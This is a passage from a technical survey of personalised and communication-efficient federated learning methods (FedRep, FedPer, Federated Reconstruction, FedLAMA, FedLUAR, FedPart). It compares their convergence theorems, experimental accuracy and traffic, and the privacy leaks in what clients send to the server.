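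Accuracy after personalisation can be misleading. In Oh and colleagues' most favourable FedAvg setting, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 37.3% to 77.5% for clients with at most ten classes, but only from 46.9% to 51.9% for clients whose pictures could come from all hundred. Telling ten classes apart is easier than telling a hundred apart, and a client with fewer classes has more examples of each. This probably also explains why FedPer scores higher when the clients' data differ than when they do not, a result the survey calls surprising.

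### Why each client needs less data as others join

A FedRep client starts each round with many gradient steps on its head. The head has few parameters, so a little data is enough to fit it well before the client trains the body. Collins and colleagues prove that this recovers the right shared features in a linear setting, where client i's labels follow

y = wᵢ*ᵀ B*ᵀ x.

The input x has d entries. The matrix B*, with d rows and k columns, reduces them to k features that are the same for every client, and wᵢ* is client i's own list of k weights. The theorem concerns the case where k is much smaller than d, and it assumes the following:

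- The labels follow the formula exactly, without noise.
- Every client's inputs have mean zero, uncorrelated entries of equal variance and no heavy tails, so clients differ only in their heads.
- The true heads of any group of clients that the server might pick for a round together cover all k features. If no client's label depended on some feature, no data could reveal that feature.
- The heads all have the same length, and the columns of B* are perpendicular and of length one.
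- In each round a client draws fresh examples, finds the best head exactly and takes one gradient step on the body.

Let dist(B, B*) be the sine of the largest angle between the k-dimensional spaces that B and B* pick out, so that zero means the same features. With high probability, after T rounds,

dist(Bᵀ, B*) ≤ (1 − ηE₀σ²/2)^(T/2) · dist(B⁰, B*),

where Bᵀ here means the server's matrix after round T, η is the step size, E₀ measures how good the starting point was and σ measures how evenly the clients' heads cover the features. The distance shrinks by a constant factor per round. If the bracket equals 0.9, about 44 rounds cut the bound tenfold.

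The number of examples a client needs in each round is of the order

k²d/(rn) + k³ log(rn),

where n is the number of clients and r the fraction that take part. A client training alone needs a number of order d. The body contains dk unknown numbers, but they are the same for everyone, so the examples of all participants help to pin them down and each client has to supply only a share. The head contains k unknowns, which the client has to estimate by itself. The logarithm covers the risk that one client among many draws an unlucky sample.

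Without k, r and the constants, the formula is d/n + log n. With d = 1,000, it gives about 102 for 10 clients, 15 for 100 and 8 for 1,000, but 9 for 10,000. Most of the saving is therefore reached by the time there are as many clients as input entries. A client that joins after training needs only about k examples, because it just has to fit a head.

To find a good starting point, the theorem's procedure has every client send the server the average of y²xxᵀ over its examples. Collins and colleagues say this does not compromise privacy, but the step deserves more suspicion. With a single example, every row of that matrix is a multiple of the input x. With fewer than d examples, the rows are mixtures of the client's inputs, much like the gradient of a fully connected layer. Practical systems can probably skip the step, since FedRep converged just as well from a random start in their simulations.

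The theorem also assumes that one set of k features can fit every client perfectly. *Federated Representation Learning in the Under-Parameterized Regime* (2024) studies shared layers that are too small for that. The problem then resembles finding the two thin matrices whose product comes closest to a given matrix. The paper also reviews a 2022 analysis of the case with noisy labels. For M clients with N examples each, the bound in that analysis scales as √(d/(MN)), up to logarithms, so pooling data still helps.

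### FedRep against simpler methods

Collins and colleagues then tested on real data, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round. The tweets come from 183 Twitter users, and the task is to classify them as positive or negative. The handwritten letters are divided among 150 clients. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on the clients' own test data.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2 classes per client | CIFAR-10, 5 classes per client | CIFAR-100, 20 classes per client | Tweets | Letters |
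|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 89.8 | 70.7 | 41.3 | 69.9 | 60.9 |
| FedAvg | 42.7 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| FedAvg, then each client tunes the head | 87.7 | 73.7 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| LG-FedAvg | 84.1 | 63.0 | 38.8 | 70.4 | 62.1 |
| FedPer | 87.1 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 72.1 | 76.9 |
| FedRep | 87.7 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 72.4 | 78.6 |

FedRep beat FedPer in all five of these settings and in two more that Collins and colleagues ran. Its clients also did more work, since they trained the head for ten passes through their data before training the body for one to five. FedRep's gains over plain FedAvg are large, but most of them disappear when each client tunes the head of the finished FedAvg model. That method came within two points of FedRep in six of the seven settings and was slightly ahead in one of those six. FedRep led clearly only on the letters, by about six points. Oh and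 colleagues also report that FedAvg followed by fine-tuning beat most of the personalised methods they compared, though not their own.

Clients with two classes and 500 pictures each did best training alone, as Liang and colleagues' formula would suggest for very different clients with enough data. When Collins and colleagues spread the same pictures over 1,000 clients, 50 each, training alone reached 78.3% and FedRep 83.3%. LG-FedAvg did worse than training alone in all five CIFAR settings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LG-FedAvg, because Collins and colleagues started it from random weights, while Liang and colleagues had started it from a model already trained for many rounds with FedAvg.

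### Simultaneous or alternating updates

Pillutla and colleagues analyse the two ways of training a split model for non-linear networks. In FedSim, as in FedPer, each local step computes the gradients for u and vᵢ at the same point and updates both. In FedAlt, as in FedRep, the device first takes all its steps on vᵢ with u fixed, then all its steps on u with the new vᵢ fixed.

The difference shows up in a model with one shared weight u and one personal weight v, which predicts uv when the right answer is 2. The loss is ½(uv − 2)², so the gradient for u is (uv − 2)v and the gradient for v is (uv − 2)u. Both methods start at u = 1 and v = 0 with a step size of 0.5. Under FedSim, v moves to 1, but u does not move because its gradient has v as a factor and v is still zero, so the prediction is 1. Under FedAlt, v moves to 1 first, the gradient for u becomes −1, and u moves to 1.5, so the prediction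 is 1.5.

Their theorems show that both methods approach a point where the gradients for u and for all the vᵢ vanish, even if only m of the n devices take part in a round. This does not guarantee that the resulting model is good. After T rounds the leading term of the bound is proportional to √(S/T), where S is

FedAlt: δ²(1 − m/n)/Lᵤ + σᵤ²/Lᵤ + σᵥ²(m + χ²(n − m))/(Lᵥn),
FedSim: (1 + χ²) · [δ²(1 − m/n)/Lᵤ + σᵤ²/Lᵤ + σᵥ²m/(Lᵥn)].

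Here σᵤ and σᵥ measure the noise in the gradients for u and v, δ measures how far the devices disagree about u, and Lᵤ and Lᵥ limit how fast the gradients change. The number χ measures how strongly u and v affect each other's gradients. A device with little data can use all of it in every step, which makes σᵥ zero. FedSim's S is then 1 + χ² times as large as FedAlt's, so if χ = 1 it needs about twice as many rounds for the same bound. FedSim has the better bound only when fewer than half of the devices take part and the personal gradients are noisy.

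In FedAlt, the server's random choice of devices affects the new personal parameters, and the update of u in the same round depends on those parameters. The usual proof, which averages over the random choice of devices, therefore does not work. Pillutla and colleagues instead average as if every device had updated its personal part, and show that the resulting error is small when the learning rates are small.

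### Words, landmarks, handwriting and speech

The experiments covered four tasks whose data divide naturally by person: predicting the next word for 1,000 users of the question site Stack Overflow, recognising landmarks in photographs by 823 Wikipedia contributors, recognising characters written by 1,114 people, and transcribing the speech of 902 readers. The networks had between 6 and 15 million parameters, and all methods started from a model already trained with FedAvg.

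Pillutla and colleagues compared three choices of personal part: a layer at the input end, a layer at the output end, and adapters. Adapters are usually added to a frozen model, but here the devices also trained the rest of the model and sent its updates. Under full personalisation, each device has its own copy of every parameter. Some of these methods also pull that copy towards a shared reference model, so the device has to hold two complete models in memory.

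The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over devices. The partial methods use FedAlt. The speech row gives word error rate instead, where lower is better.

| Task | FedAvg | Full fine-tuning | Personal input layer | Personal output layer | Personal adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 23.82 | 25.20 | 24.44 | 25.05 | 24.82 |
| Landmarks | 51.43 | 62.85 | 53.94 | 56.64 | 66.41 |
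| Characters | 93.18 | 94.13 | 93.62 | 93.57 | 94.13 |
| Speech (errors) | – | 15.55 | 15.13 | 15.53 | 15.50 |

On next-word prediction, personalising adapters with 1.2% of the parameters gave 72% of the gain from the best full personalisation, and personalising an output layer with 14% of the parameters gave nearly 90%. On landmark recognition, adapters beat full personalisation by 3.5 points. A device had photographs of about 25 of the 2,028 landmarks, and nearly a quarter of its test photographs showed landmarks absent from its training data. Retraining the whole network on so few pictures makes it worse at recognising the other landmarks. Adapters change less of the network, so it keeps more of that ability.

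The best part to personalise depends on how people differ. Pillutla and colleagues suggest that Stack Overflow users choose different next words in the same context, which favours a personal output layer. The readers in the speech data all read standard literary English in different voices and accents, which favours a personal input layer. However, the best and worst methods differ by only about 0.4 points on the speech data.

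FedAlt beat FedSim in eight of the nine comparisons on words, landmarks and characters, usually by less than half a percentage point. The exception was a personal input layer for next-word prediction, where FedSim scored 24.81% and FedAlt 24.44%. Leaving the shared parameters as FedAvg had trained them and tuning only the personal layer beat both, at 24.96%. Further joint training mattered more for landmarks, where it raised the adapters' score from 63.86% to 66.41%.

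These averages include some devices that personalisation made worse. Every Stack Overflow device became more accurate on its own training data, but some became less accurate on new text. Most of these devices had few training examples, but so did many of those that improved most. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not solve the problem. Stronger penalties for moving away from the shared model made results vary less across devices but lowered the average.

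### Later methods and their price

In the bounds of Pillutla and colleagues, extra local steps do not speed up training and sampling more devices does not average out the noise in the shared gradient. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, prove a bound in which both help, which explains more of what practitioners see. They analyse FedAvg-P, which is FedSim with adjustable step sizes for merging the results of local training. When all clients take part in every round, their proof no longer needs to assume a limit on how much the clients' gradients differ. Their second method, Scaffold-P, removes the need for that assumption when only some clients take part. Each client keeps a running estimate of its own gradient for the shared parameters, the server keeps the average of these estimates, and the client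 corrects every local step by the difference between the two.

Nikoloutsopoulos, Koutsopoulos and Titsias (2022), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Exact Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reduce the computation on the device. A client trains only its head for all but the last local step, then computes one gradient for the head and body together and sends the body's part to the server. While the body is fixed, its features for each example stay the same, so the client passes its data through the body only twice per round. They report better results than FedPer on five image datasets. The server receives a single-step gradient, the kind on which gradient matching works best, although it does not know the head that produced it.

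More recent gains have come partly from sharing the head as well. *Optimizing Personalized Federated Learning through Adaptive Layer-Wise Learning* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared earlier methods on seven combinations of network and data, with 20 clients whose class proportions differed sharply. On CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer ResNet, FedAvg reached 37.1%, FedRep 53.9% and FedPer 54.3%. FedALA, in which each client blends the shared head into its own with a separate learned proportion for each weight, reached 58.7%. It beat FedRep and FedPer, which both keep the head personal, in all seven comparisons. It also converged in 76 rounds, compared with 184 for FedPer.

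Their own method, FLAYER, blends the two heads according to how accurate the client's model was in the previous round. Clients upload only the weights that changed most, and the fraction grows with depth, from about a tenth of the weights in the lowest layers to all of them in the last. The average gain over the six earlier methods was 7.2%. But FLAYER clients upload the whole last layer, which FedRep clients keep local, and that layer's gradient can reveal labels.

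*FedTP* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) also uses "personalised" to mean something other than personal parameters. It works with transformers, networks whose self-attention layers determine how much each part of the input should influence the others. The paper found that averaging these layers across clients with different data blurred what each client's model attended to. Clients could keep the layers local, but FedTP instead has the server generate them for each client with a second network, called a hypernetwork. Clients then train the layers locally and send back the changes. Each client therefore has its own attention layers, but the server knows their weights.

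Personal heads can also lose to clients working alone, as they did in the driving experiment by Verhoog and colleagues.

### Rebuilding personal parameters on demand

FedPer and FedRep assume that a client still has its head from the last round in which it took part. This is reasonable for ten hospitals but not for phones. A system that samples 200 phones in each of 2,500 rounds makes 500,000 selections, which is at most 0.5% of a population of 100 million. Almost every phone would finish with no personal parameters, and most of those that took part would do so only once. In *Federated Reconstruction* (2021), Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues at Google therefore have clients rebuild their personal parameters whenever they need them. One round works like this:

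1. The server sends the shared parameters g to the sampled clients.
2. Each client splits its data into a support set and a query set.
3. The client gives its personal parameters random starting values and trains them on the support set, with g fixed.
4. It then fixes the personal parameters and trains g on the query set.
5. It sends the change in g to the server and can discard the personal parameters.
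6. The server averages the changes, weighting each by the size of the client's query set.

A phone that never took part in training follows step 3 once, without contacting the server, and can keep the result indefinitely. Clients follow the same step during training, so the model is trained for what a new phone will have to do. Let R(Dₛ, g) be the personal parameters that a client rebuilds from its support set Dₛ. The method looks for the g that minimises the average query loss of the pair (g, R(Dₛ, g)). This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. The update treats the rebuilt parameters as constants, ignoring how they depend on g. Including that dependence would require memory that grows with the square of the number of personal parameters.

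### Films and slang

Singhal and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, a set of about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. They used matrix factorisation, which gives each film and each user a list of 50 numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A server that holds a user's list can predict that person's taste in every film, so the user lists are the personal parameters and the film lists are shared. The table gives the typical error in the predicted ratings (root-mean-square error, where lower is better) and the share of predictions that round to the correct rating.

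| Training | Tested on | Error | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | Users seen in training | 0.923 | 43.2 |
| All data in one place, then rebuilding user lists | New users | 1.36 | 40.8 |
| FedAvg | Users seen in training | 0.939 | 41.5 |
| FedAvg, then rebuilding user lists | New users | 0.934 | 40.0 |
| Federated Reconstruction | New users | 0.907 | 43.3 |

The rows for new users are the fair comparison, because the other rows use different test ratings. There, the shared film lists from Federated Reconstruction worked best, which supports practising the rebuilding step during training. The 1.36 figure is unstable, since results from repeated samples of 50 users varied by about 0.5. For this model, FedAvg gives the same result as FedPer because each client changes only its own user list. Singhal and colleagues suspect that these user lists had become outdated between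 a client's turns.

The second test was next-word prediction on Stack Overflow posts, with 342,477 training clients and 38,758 others held back for testing. Language models usually have a fixed vocabulary and treat every other word as unknown. Singhal and colleagues gave each client 500 personal slots for unknown words, each with its own list of numbers. A fixed rule assigns every unknown word to a slot. Two people's slang can be assigned the same slot number without interfering, because each person's slots are private.

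The personal slots raised accuracy over a fully shared model from 26.7% to 27.7% with a shared vocabulary of 10,000 words, and from 24.3% to 29.6% with 1,000 words. The smaller vocabulary covers 49% of the words people typed, compared with 87% for the larger one, so the personal slots get more training examples. However, the model can suggest fewer words.

Sharing the slots during training and then fine-tuning them on each client gave 27.9% and 30.0%, hardly more than rebuilding them from scratch. Fine-tuning the whole model did better, with 28.8% and 30.8%. Rebuilding the slots and then fine-tuning the shared part on each client gave 28.6% and 30.7%. The slots contain only 48,000 numbers, so leaving them out of the messages saves little. Most of the saving comes from the smaller vocabulary they allow, since the input lists for 10,000 words contain 960,000 numbers and those for 1,000 words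 contain 96,000.

One gradient step on the personal parameters recovered most of the accuracy on both tasks. When these parameters were not rebuilt, the film model was useless, while the word model kept more than 90% of its accuracy. A new user with no data can therefore use the word model.

### The keyboard

Google then used Federated Reconstruction to recommend GIFs and stickers in a mobile keyboard with hundreds of millions of clients. People differ widely in which ones they send, so the problem is similar to recommending films. The models covered from hundreds to tens of thousands of items.

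Running the method on real phones required some changes. Many people had sent only a few stickers, so clients used the same examples for rebuilding and updating. In the MovieLens test, doing this had reduced the share of correct ratings from 43.3% to 42.5%. The server also discarded updates from clients with too few examples, and invited more phones than it needed because some dropped out before replying. Singhal and colleagues note that ignoring phones that drop out raises a question of fairness, which they leave open.

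The new model raised the click-through rate on recommendations by 29.3%. The paper does not describe the recommender that the model replaced or how long the comparison ran, so the result shows that the method works at this scale but not how much of the improvement came from personal parameters.

Keeping the user's list on the phone only partly protects it. In plain matrix factorisation with squared error, each step changes an item's list by a multiple of the user's list, and items the user never used do not change. Suppose a user's list is (0.5, −1) and the update changes one sticker's list by (0.1, −0.2), another's by (−0.05, 0.1) and no others. The server can see that the user sent those two stickers and that the user's list is a multiple of (0.5, −1), because both changes are. Only the list's length and sign remain hidden. More local steps do not hide its direction, since the phone holds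 its list fixed while it updates the items.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that existing gradient attacks may not apply to their method, because the server sees only some of the parameters and only the effect of the query set. They also say the method has no formal guarantee, and they recommend secure aggregation or differential privacy for the most sensitive uses. Secure aggregation would reduce this leak by combining many users' changes to each sticker. They mention neither protection in their account of the keyboard.

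## Sending fewer layers per round: FedLAMA and FedPart

A FedRep client sends the shared layers in every round it joins and never sends its head. Clients can also save communication by sharing every layer but sending some less often. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million weights, or 45 MB at four bytes each, and a FedAvg client uploads all of them in every round. FedLAMA and FedPart both reduce the amount uploaded. Between uploads of a layer, FedLAMA's clients keep training it, whereas FedPart's clients freeze it.

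### FedLAMA: averaging similar layers less often

Taking more local steps between averages saves communication but lets the clients' models drift apart. Layers do not all drift equally, though, so Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Layer-wise Adaptive Model Aggregation for Scalable Federated Learning*, lengthen the interval only for layers that differ little between clients. Their measure for layer l is the discrepancy per parameter and step,

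d_l = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖u_l − x_lⁱ‖² / (τ_l · dim(u_l)),

where m is the number of clients, x_lⁱ is client i's copy of the layer, u_l is the average of the copies, τ_l is the number of local steps since the last average and dim(u_l) is the number of weights in the layer. If two clients hold 1.0 and 1.2 for the same weight, the average is 1.1, each client is 0.1 away from it, and the weight contributes 0.01. Because the cost of sending a layer grows with its number of weights, d_l shows how much disagreement each uploaded number removes.

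FedLAMA has two settings, a base interval τ′ and a factor φ, usually 2 or 4. It works like this:

1. At first, the clients average every layer after every τ′ local steps.
2. After φτ′ steps, the algorithm ranks the layers from the smallest d_l to the largest.
3. It goes down the ranking and computes two shares after each layer: the share of the total discrepancy in the layers it has passed, and the share of the model's weights in the layers still ahead.
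4. The first share rises and the second falls. Layers ranked before the point where the two curves cross get the longer interval φτ′, and the others keep τ′.
5. The algorithm repeats the ranking every φτ′ steps, when the clients have just averaged the whole model.

Suppose three layers have 100, 300 and 600 weights and total discrepancies of 4, 4 and 2. The largest layer comes first because it has the least discrepancy per weight. It holds 20% of the total discrepancy, and the other two layers hold 40% of the weights. Adding the middle layer would raise the share of discrepancy to 60% and cut the share of remaining weights to 10%. The curves cross between these two points, so only the largest layer gets the longer interval.

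For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the curves crossed after nine layers, at about 0.2. Those nine layers held about 80% of the weights but caused only about 20% of the discrepancy. Averaging them φ times less often multiplies that 20% of the discrepancy by φ and divides 80% of the communication by φ. Traffic should therefore fall to 60% of the original at φ = 2 and to 40% at φ = 4. Lee and colleagues measured 62% and 42%. The longer intervals went mostly to the large layers near the output, so clients send the small layers near the input most often.

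The table gives accuracy in per cent for 128 clients and, in brackets, traffic relative to the first column. The base interval is six steps, or ten for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. "Uneven" means that Lee and colleagues drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1, which is low enough that a few classes dominate most clients' data. In the last three rows, a random quarter of the clients took part at a time.

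| Data | FedAvg, base interval | FedAvg, longer intervals | FedLAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly spread | 88.4 | 84.7 (50%), 80.3 (25%) | 88.4 (62%), 86.2 (42%) |
| CIFAR-100, evenly spread | 76.5 | 67.0 (50%), 45.0 (25%) | 76.0 (66%), 76.2 (40%) |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 88.6 | 76.6 (25%) | 86.1 (40%) |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | 79.2 | 76.2 (50%) | 77.8 (63%) |
| FEMNIST | 86.0 | 85.4 (50%), 84.0 (25%) | 86.0 (53%), 85.6 (30%) |

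The clearest evidence comes from the rows where FedLAMA beat FedAvg with less traffic. On evenly spread CIFAR-100, FedLAMA reached 76.2% with 40% of the traffic, while FedAvg reached 67.0% with 50%. FedLAMA also did better with less traffic on FEMNIST, but only by 0.2 points. The two uneven CIFAR rows are harder to judge because FedLAMA sent more data than the FedAvg runs it beat. For uneven CIFAR-10, another table in the paper lists 84.0% instead of 88.6% for what appears to be the same FedAvg baseline, so FedLAMA either lost about 2.5 points or gained about 2.

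Lee and colleagues simulated the clients and counted the data sent, but did not measure time. A FedLAMA client still contacts the server every τ′ steps, so its messages get smaller but not fewer.

FedLAMA's convergence proof treats every layer as if it had the longest averaging interval, φτ′ steps. The proof therefore shows that FedLAMA converges, but not that choosing layers by discrepancy is better than averaging all of them at that interval. It also establishes a speed-up proportional to the number of clients once the number of rounds exceeds the cube of that number, which is about two million rounds for 128 clients.

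A FedLAMA client sends every layer to the server, and the longer intervals between uploads give little protection by themselves. The intervals were at most 48 steps in the CIFAR tests, and Ghosh and Bhattacharya's attack still worked on small networks after 250 steps.

FedVF (2021) sends shared and personal layers at different frequencies instead of ranking layers by discrepancy. If a client sends a "personal" layer even occasionally, the server receives an update for it, whereas FedRep's clients never send their heads.

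### Choosing layers by their relative change

Sunwoo Lee, the lead author of the FedLAMA paper, later co-wrote *Layer-wise Update Aggregation with Recycling for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Kim, Kang and Lee, 2025), which describes FedLUAR. In this method, clients train the whole model but don't send the updates for a few layers. The server applies the previous round's updates to those layers again.

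FedLUAR chooses which layers to skip at random, with probability inversely proportional to the ratio of the length of a layer's update to the length of its weights. Suppose one layer has an update of length 0.2 and weights of length 20, and another has an update of length 0.1 and weights of length 1. The first layer's weights are changing by 1% and the second's by 10%, so FedLUAR is ten times as likely to skip the first, whereas a rule that skips small updates would skip the second. The randomness matters because a layer that is always skipped keeps being changed by the same update, which gets older each round. When Kim and colleagues always skipped the layers with the lowest ratios, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 60.2% to 48.5%, though that version also sent less than half as much data. Skipping the layers with the smallest updates gave 55.9%, with slightly more traffic than FedLUAR.

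Reusing old updates also beat leaving the skipped layers unchanged. With the same traffic, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 50.1% on CIFAR-10, from 64.7% to 73.2% on FEMNIST and from 77.1% to 82.8% on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Compared with FedAvg, FedLUAR's accuracy was about one point lower on CIFAR-10 with 47% of the traffic, two points higher on FEMNIST with 18%, and the same on AG News with 17%.

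Kim and colleagues compared FedLUAR with six other methods, but not with FedLAMA. The two papers' results aren't directly comparable either. With the same network, 128 clients, a quarter of them active and α = 0.1, FedAvg reached 61.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the 2025 paper and 88.6% in the earlier one, probably because the training budgets differed. FedLUAR also has a weaker theoretical guarantee: training gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, but only if the skipped layers account for less than a sixteenth of the squared gradient.

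### FedPart: layers that no longer fit together

FedPart starts from a different problem, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why Go Full?*. They divided 20,000 CIFAR-100 images evenly among 40 clients and measured how far the weights of an eight-layer ResNet moved at each step. In ordinary training the steps shrink as the model converges, but with FedAvg they jumped each time the clients' models were averaged. Wang and colleagues attribute this to layer mismatch, meaning that the layers within each client's model work together but the averaged layers may not.

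A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. It predicts uv, and the right answer is 2 for every client. One client ends its local training at u = 1 and v = 2, and another at u = 2 and v = 1. Both are right, but their average, u = v = 1.5, predicts 2.25. If both clients freeze u at 1 and train only v, both reach v = 2, and the average also predicts 2. The frozen weight keeps the clients' solutions compatible. Yosinski and colleagues had found a similar dependence between neighbouring layers when they froze half a network and retrained the rest.

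In FedPart, clients therefore train one layer at a time. In the main experiments, one cycle runs like this:

1. All clients train and send the whole network for five rounds, as in FedAvg.
2. The server names the layer nearest the input. Each client freezes all other layers, makes eight passes through its data and uploads the trained layer.
3. The server averages the uploads and sends the layer back, and the clients train it for a second round.
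4. The server moves on to the next layer and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has reached the output layer.

The next cycle begins with another five rounds of training the whole network. Wang and colleagues train the layers from shallow to deep because shallow layers usually converge first. They repeat the cycle because a shallow layer trained while the deeper ones are frozen has to perform some of their functions, and training it again later lets it return to detecting simple features such as edges.

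The experiments in *Why Go Full?* support both training the layers in order and starting with full-network rounds. After three cycles on CIFAR-100, the eight-layer network reached 33.6% accuracy when the clients trained the layers in order, 31.8% in reverse order and 31.4% in random order. Without the initial full-network rounds, it reached 29.5%. The paper's slides accordingly list slower learning and less sharing of knowledge as drawbacks of partial updates.

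The best evidence for layer mismatch comes from a test in which clients first trained the whole network with FedAvg for 60 rounds, until accuracy stopped improving, and then switched to FedPart, training one layer at a time. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 66.2% on CIFAR-10, from 34.2% to 36.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 16.3% to 20.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Mismatch may not fully explain the gains, because freezing most of the network also limits how far clients can drift apart and how closely they can overfit their own data.

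### What a cycle costs

If clients train each of a model's M layers for one round, they upload the whole model once in M rounds, so the average upload in the partial phase is 1/M of a full one. FedPart also has full-network rounds, which add to this. The eight-layer ResNet has ten trainable parts, because its shortcut connections have their own weights. A cycle takes 25 rounds, made up of five full rounds and 20 partial ones, two for each part. Over a cycle, a FedAvg client uploads 25 complete models. A FedPart client uploads five in the full rounds and the equivalent of two in the partial rounds, so it sends 7/25, or 28%, as much. With the 21 parts of an 18-layer ResNet, the share is 7/47, or about 15%. Both figures match the savings that Wang and colleagues report. In both cases, five-sevenths of what a FedPart client sends comes from the full rounds.

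The saving in computation is smaller. Training on a batch takes a forward pass, which computes the prediction, and a backward pass, which carries the error from the output back towards the input. Let the forward pass cost F. The backward pass costs about 2F, so a full training step costs 3F. If only layer i of M equally expensive layers trains, the forward pass still runs through the whole network, but the backward pass can stop once it reaches layer i. It covers all M layers when the first layer trains and a single layer when the last one trains, and the average is (M + 1)/2. The average cost of a step is then

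F + 2F · (M + 1)/(2M) = F(2 + 1/M).

Dividing by 3F gives 70% for M = 10, and the ratio approaches two thirds as M grows. Wang and colleagues report a saving of 27% when the full rounds are included.

The estimate of two thirds is probably too high. In each layer, the backward pass computes the gradient for the layer's weights and passes the error to the layer below. Frozen layers between the trained layer and the output only need to pass the error on. If the two operations take equal computation, software that skips the unneeded weight gradients reduces the average to about half the computation of a full training step. The saving also varies between rounds. A weak device gets the least relief when the first layer trains, because the error has to pass through the whole network.

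### Where FedPart gains and loses accuracy

The table shows results for the 18-layer ResNet with data spread evenly over 40 clients. It lists accuracy in per cent after one, two and three cycles, and the last column gives the uploads after three cycles.

| Data | FedAvg | FedPart | Uploads, FedAvg and FedPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4, 61.4, 61.7 | 53.5, 57.5, 59.2 | 246 GB and 37 GB |
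| CIFAR-100 | 30.4, 31.9, 32.0 | 27.8, 31.6, 33.4 | 247 GB and 37 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 13.7, 13.7, 13.7 | 12.0, 15.1, 17.1 | 248 GB and 37 GB |

Wang and colleagues report the upload figures as per client, but they fit the total for all 40 clients. Three cycles take 141 rounds, and 141 uploads of 45 MB come to about 6 GB per client, or 250 GB for 40 clients. The ratio between the methods' uploads is the same either way.

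After one cycle, FedPart trailed FedAvg on all three datasets. By the third, it led on two but was still 2.5 points behind on CIFAR-10. FedPart learns more slowly per round but sends far less data, so it looks better when traffic is the limit. On CIFAR-10, three cycles of FedPart reached 59.2% accuracy with 37 GB of traffic, while one cycle of FedAvg reached 59.4% with 82 GB.

In their introduction, Wang and colleagues report a 24.8% improvement on Tiny-ImageNet. This is the relative increase from 13.7% to 17.1%, a gain of 3.4 percentage points. Elsewhere the paper reports another 3.4-point gain, from 17.4% to 20.8%, as 3.4%.

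The baseline for the headline result was also weak, because FedAvg made no progress on Tiny-ImageNet after the first cycle with the 18-layer network. With the eight-layer network, FedAvg reached 17.7% accuracy with about 20 GB of communication, beating FedPart on the 18-layer network on both measures. FedPart has a real advantage on the eight-layer network, where it reached 21.4% with 7 GB, but its 18-layer result mostly shows it compensating for an unsuitable choice of network.

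The two methods were about equally accurate on text. After five cycles, a small transformer classified 92.1% of AG News articles correctly with FedAvg and 92.0% with FedPart, which sent about a third as much data.

The gains shrink when clients' data differ. With α = 1, a moderate imbalance, FedPart led by one point on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on Tiny-ImageNet, all with the eight-layer network. With α = 0.1, the paper compares the methods only on CIFAR-10. FedPart scored 44.0% and FedAvg 33.8% after one cycle, but after two the scores were 44.4% and 44.1%. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the shared model, reached 46.9% alone and 45.4% combined with FedPart. Freezing seems to help with mismatch between layers, but much less with clients whose data pull the model in different directions.

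FedPart still finished ahead when only a random fifth of 150 clients took part in each round, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on Tiny-ImageNet.

### The convergence claim

Wang and colleagues also claim a theoretical advantage. With N clients, T steps and the parameters divided into M groups, they prove that the average of

‖S ⊙ ∇f‖² is of the order 1/√(MNT),

where ∇f is the gradient of the overall loss and S is a mask that keeps the entries of the group in training and sets the rest to zero. The corresponding bound for FedAvg is 1/√(NT), so FedPart appears to converge faster by a factor of √M.

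FedAvg's bound covers the whole gradient, while FedPart's covers only the part being trained. The squared lengths of the M parts add up to the squared length of the whole gradient, so if the clients train the parts in turn and the model changes slowly, the part being trained has on average 1/M of the total. Multiplying FedPart's bound by M to cover the whole gradient gives √M/√(NT). With ten parts, FedPart's guarantee is then about 3.2 times worse than FedAvg's, not 3.2 times better as the theorem seemed to show.

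The proof also relies on an unusual third assumption, that the size of the random gradient noise differs by a factor of at most k between any two groups. It follows that the squared noise in the trained group is at most σ²k²/M, where σ² bounds the squared noise of the whole gradient. The factor of 1/M produces the apparent speed-up, but it helps only if k² is well below M.

Wang and colleagues estimated k by simulation, with 10,000 samples for each network, and found values between 1.08 and 1.18. They do not say whether the sampled masks were whole layers. Masks that pick weights at random from the entire network would almost always give values near 1, because each averages over many weights. The theorem assumes that every mask keeps the same number of weights, but layers differ greatly in size. *ParaBlock++* (Wang and Tan, 2026) divides an 18-layer ResNet into blocks that hold 1.35%, 4.49%,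 17.96% and 76.12% of its parameters. If every weight's gradient were equally noisy, the largest block would have about 56 times the squared noise of the smallest, and k would be about 7.5. With M = 4, the derived limit would then be 14σ², which is useless because the noise of the whole gradient is at most σ².

The proof also limits the number of local steps between averages to T^(1/4)/(MN)^(3/4). With 10 groups and 40 clients, this allows even one local step only after 64 million training steps. Proofs for FedAvg need a similar condition, but here the factor M raises the required number of training steps a thousandfold, so the case for FedPart depends on its experiments.

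### The server's view over a full cycle

In each partial round, the server receives one layer from each client. Over a cycle, it receives every layer twice on its own and five more times in full-network rounds. The full-network updates are ordinary FedAvg updates, so any attack that works on FedAvg also works on them. Wang and colleagues' privacy test compares single-layer updates with whole-network updates, so it doesn't cover the full-network rounds or an attacker who combines updates from several rounds.

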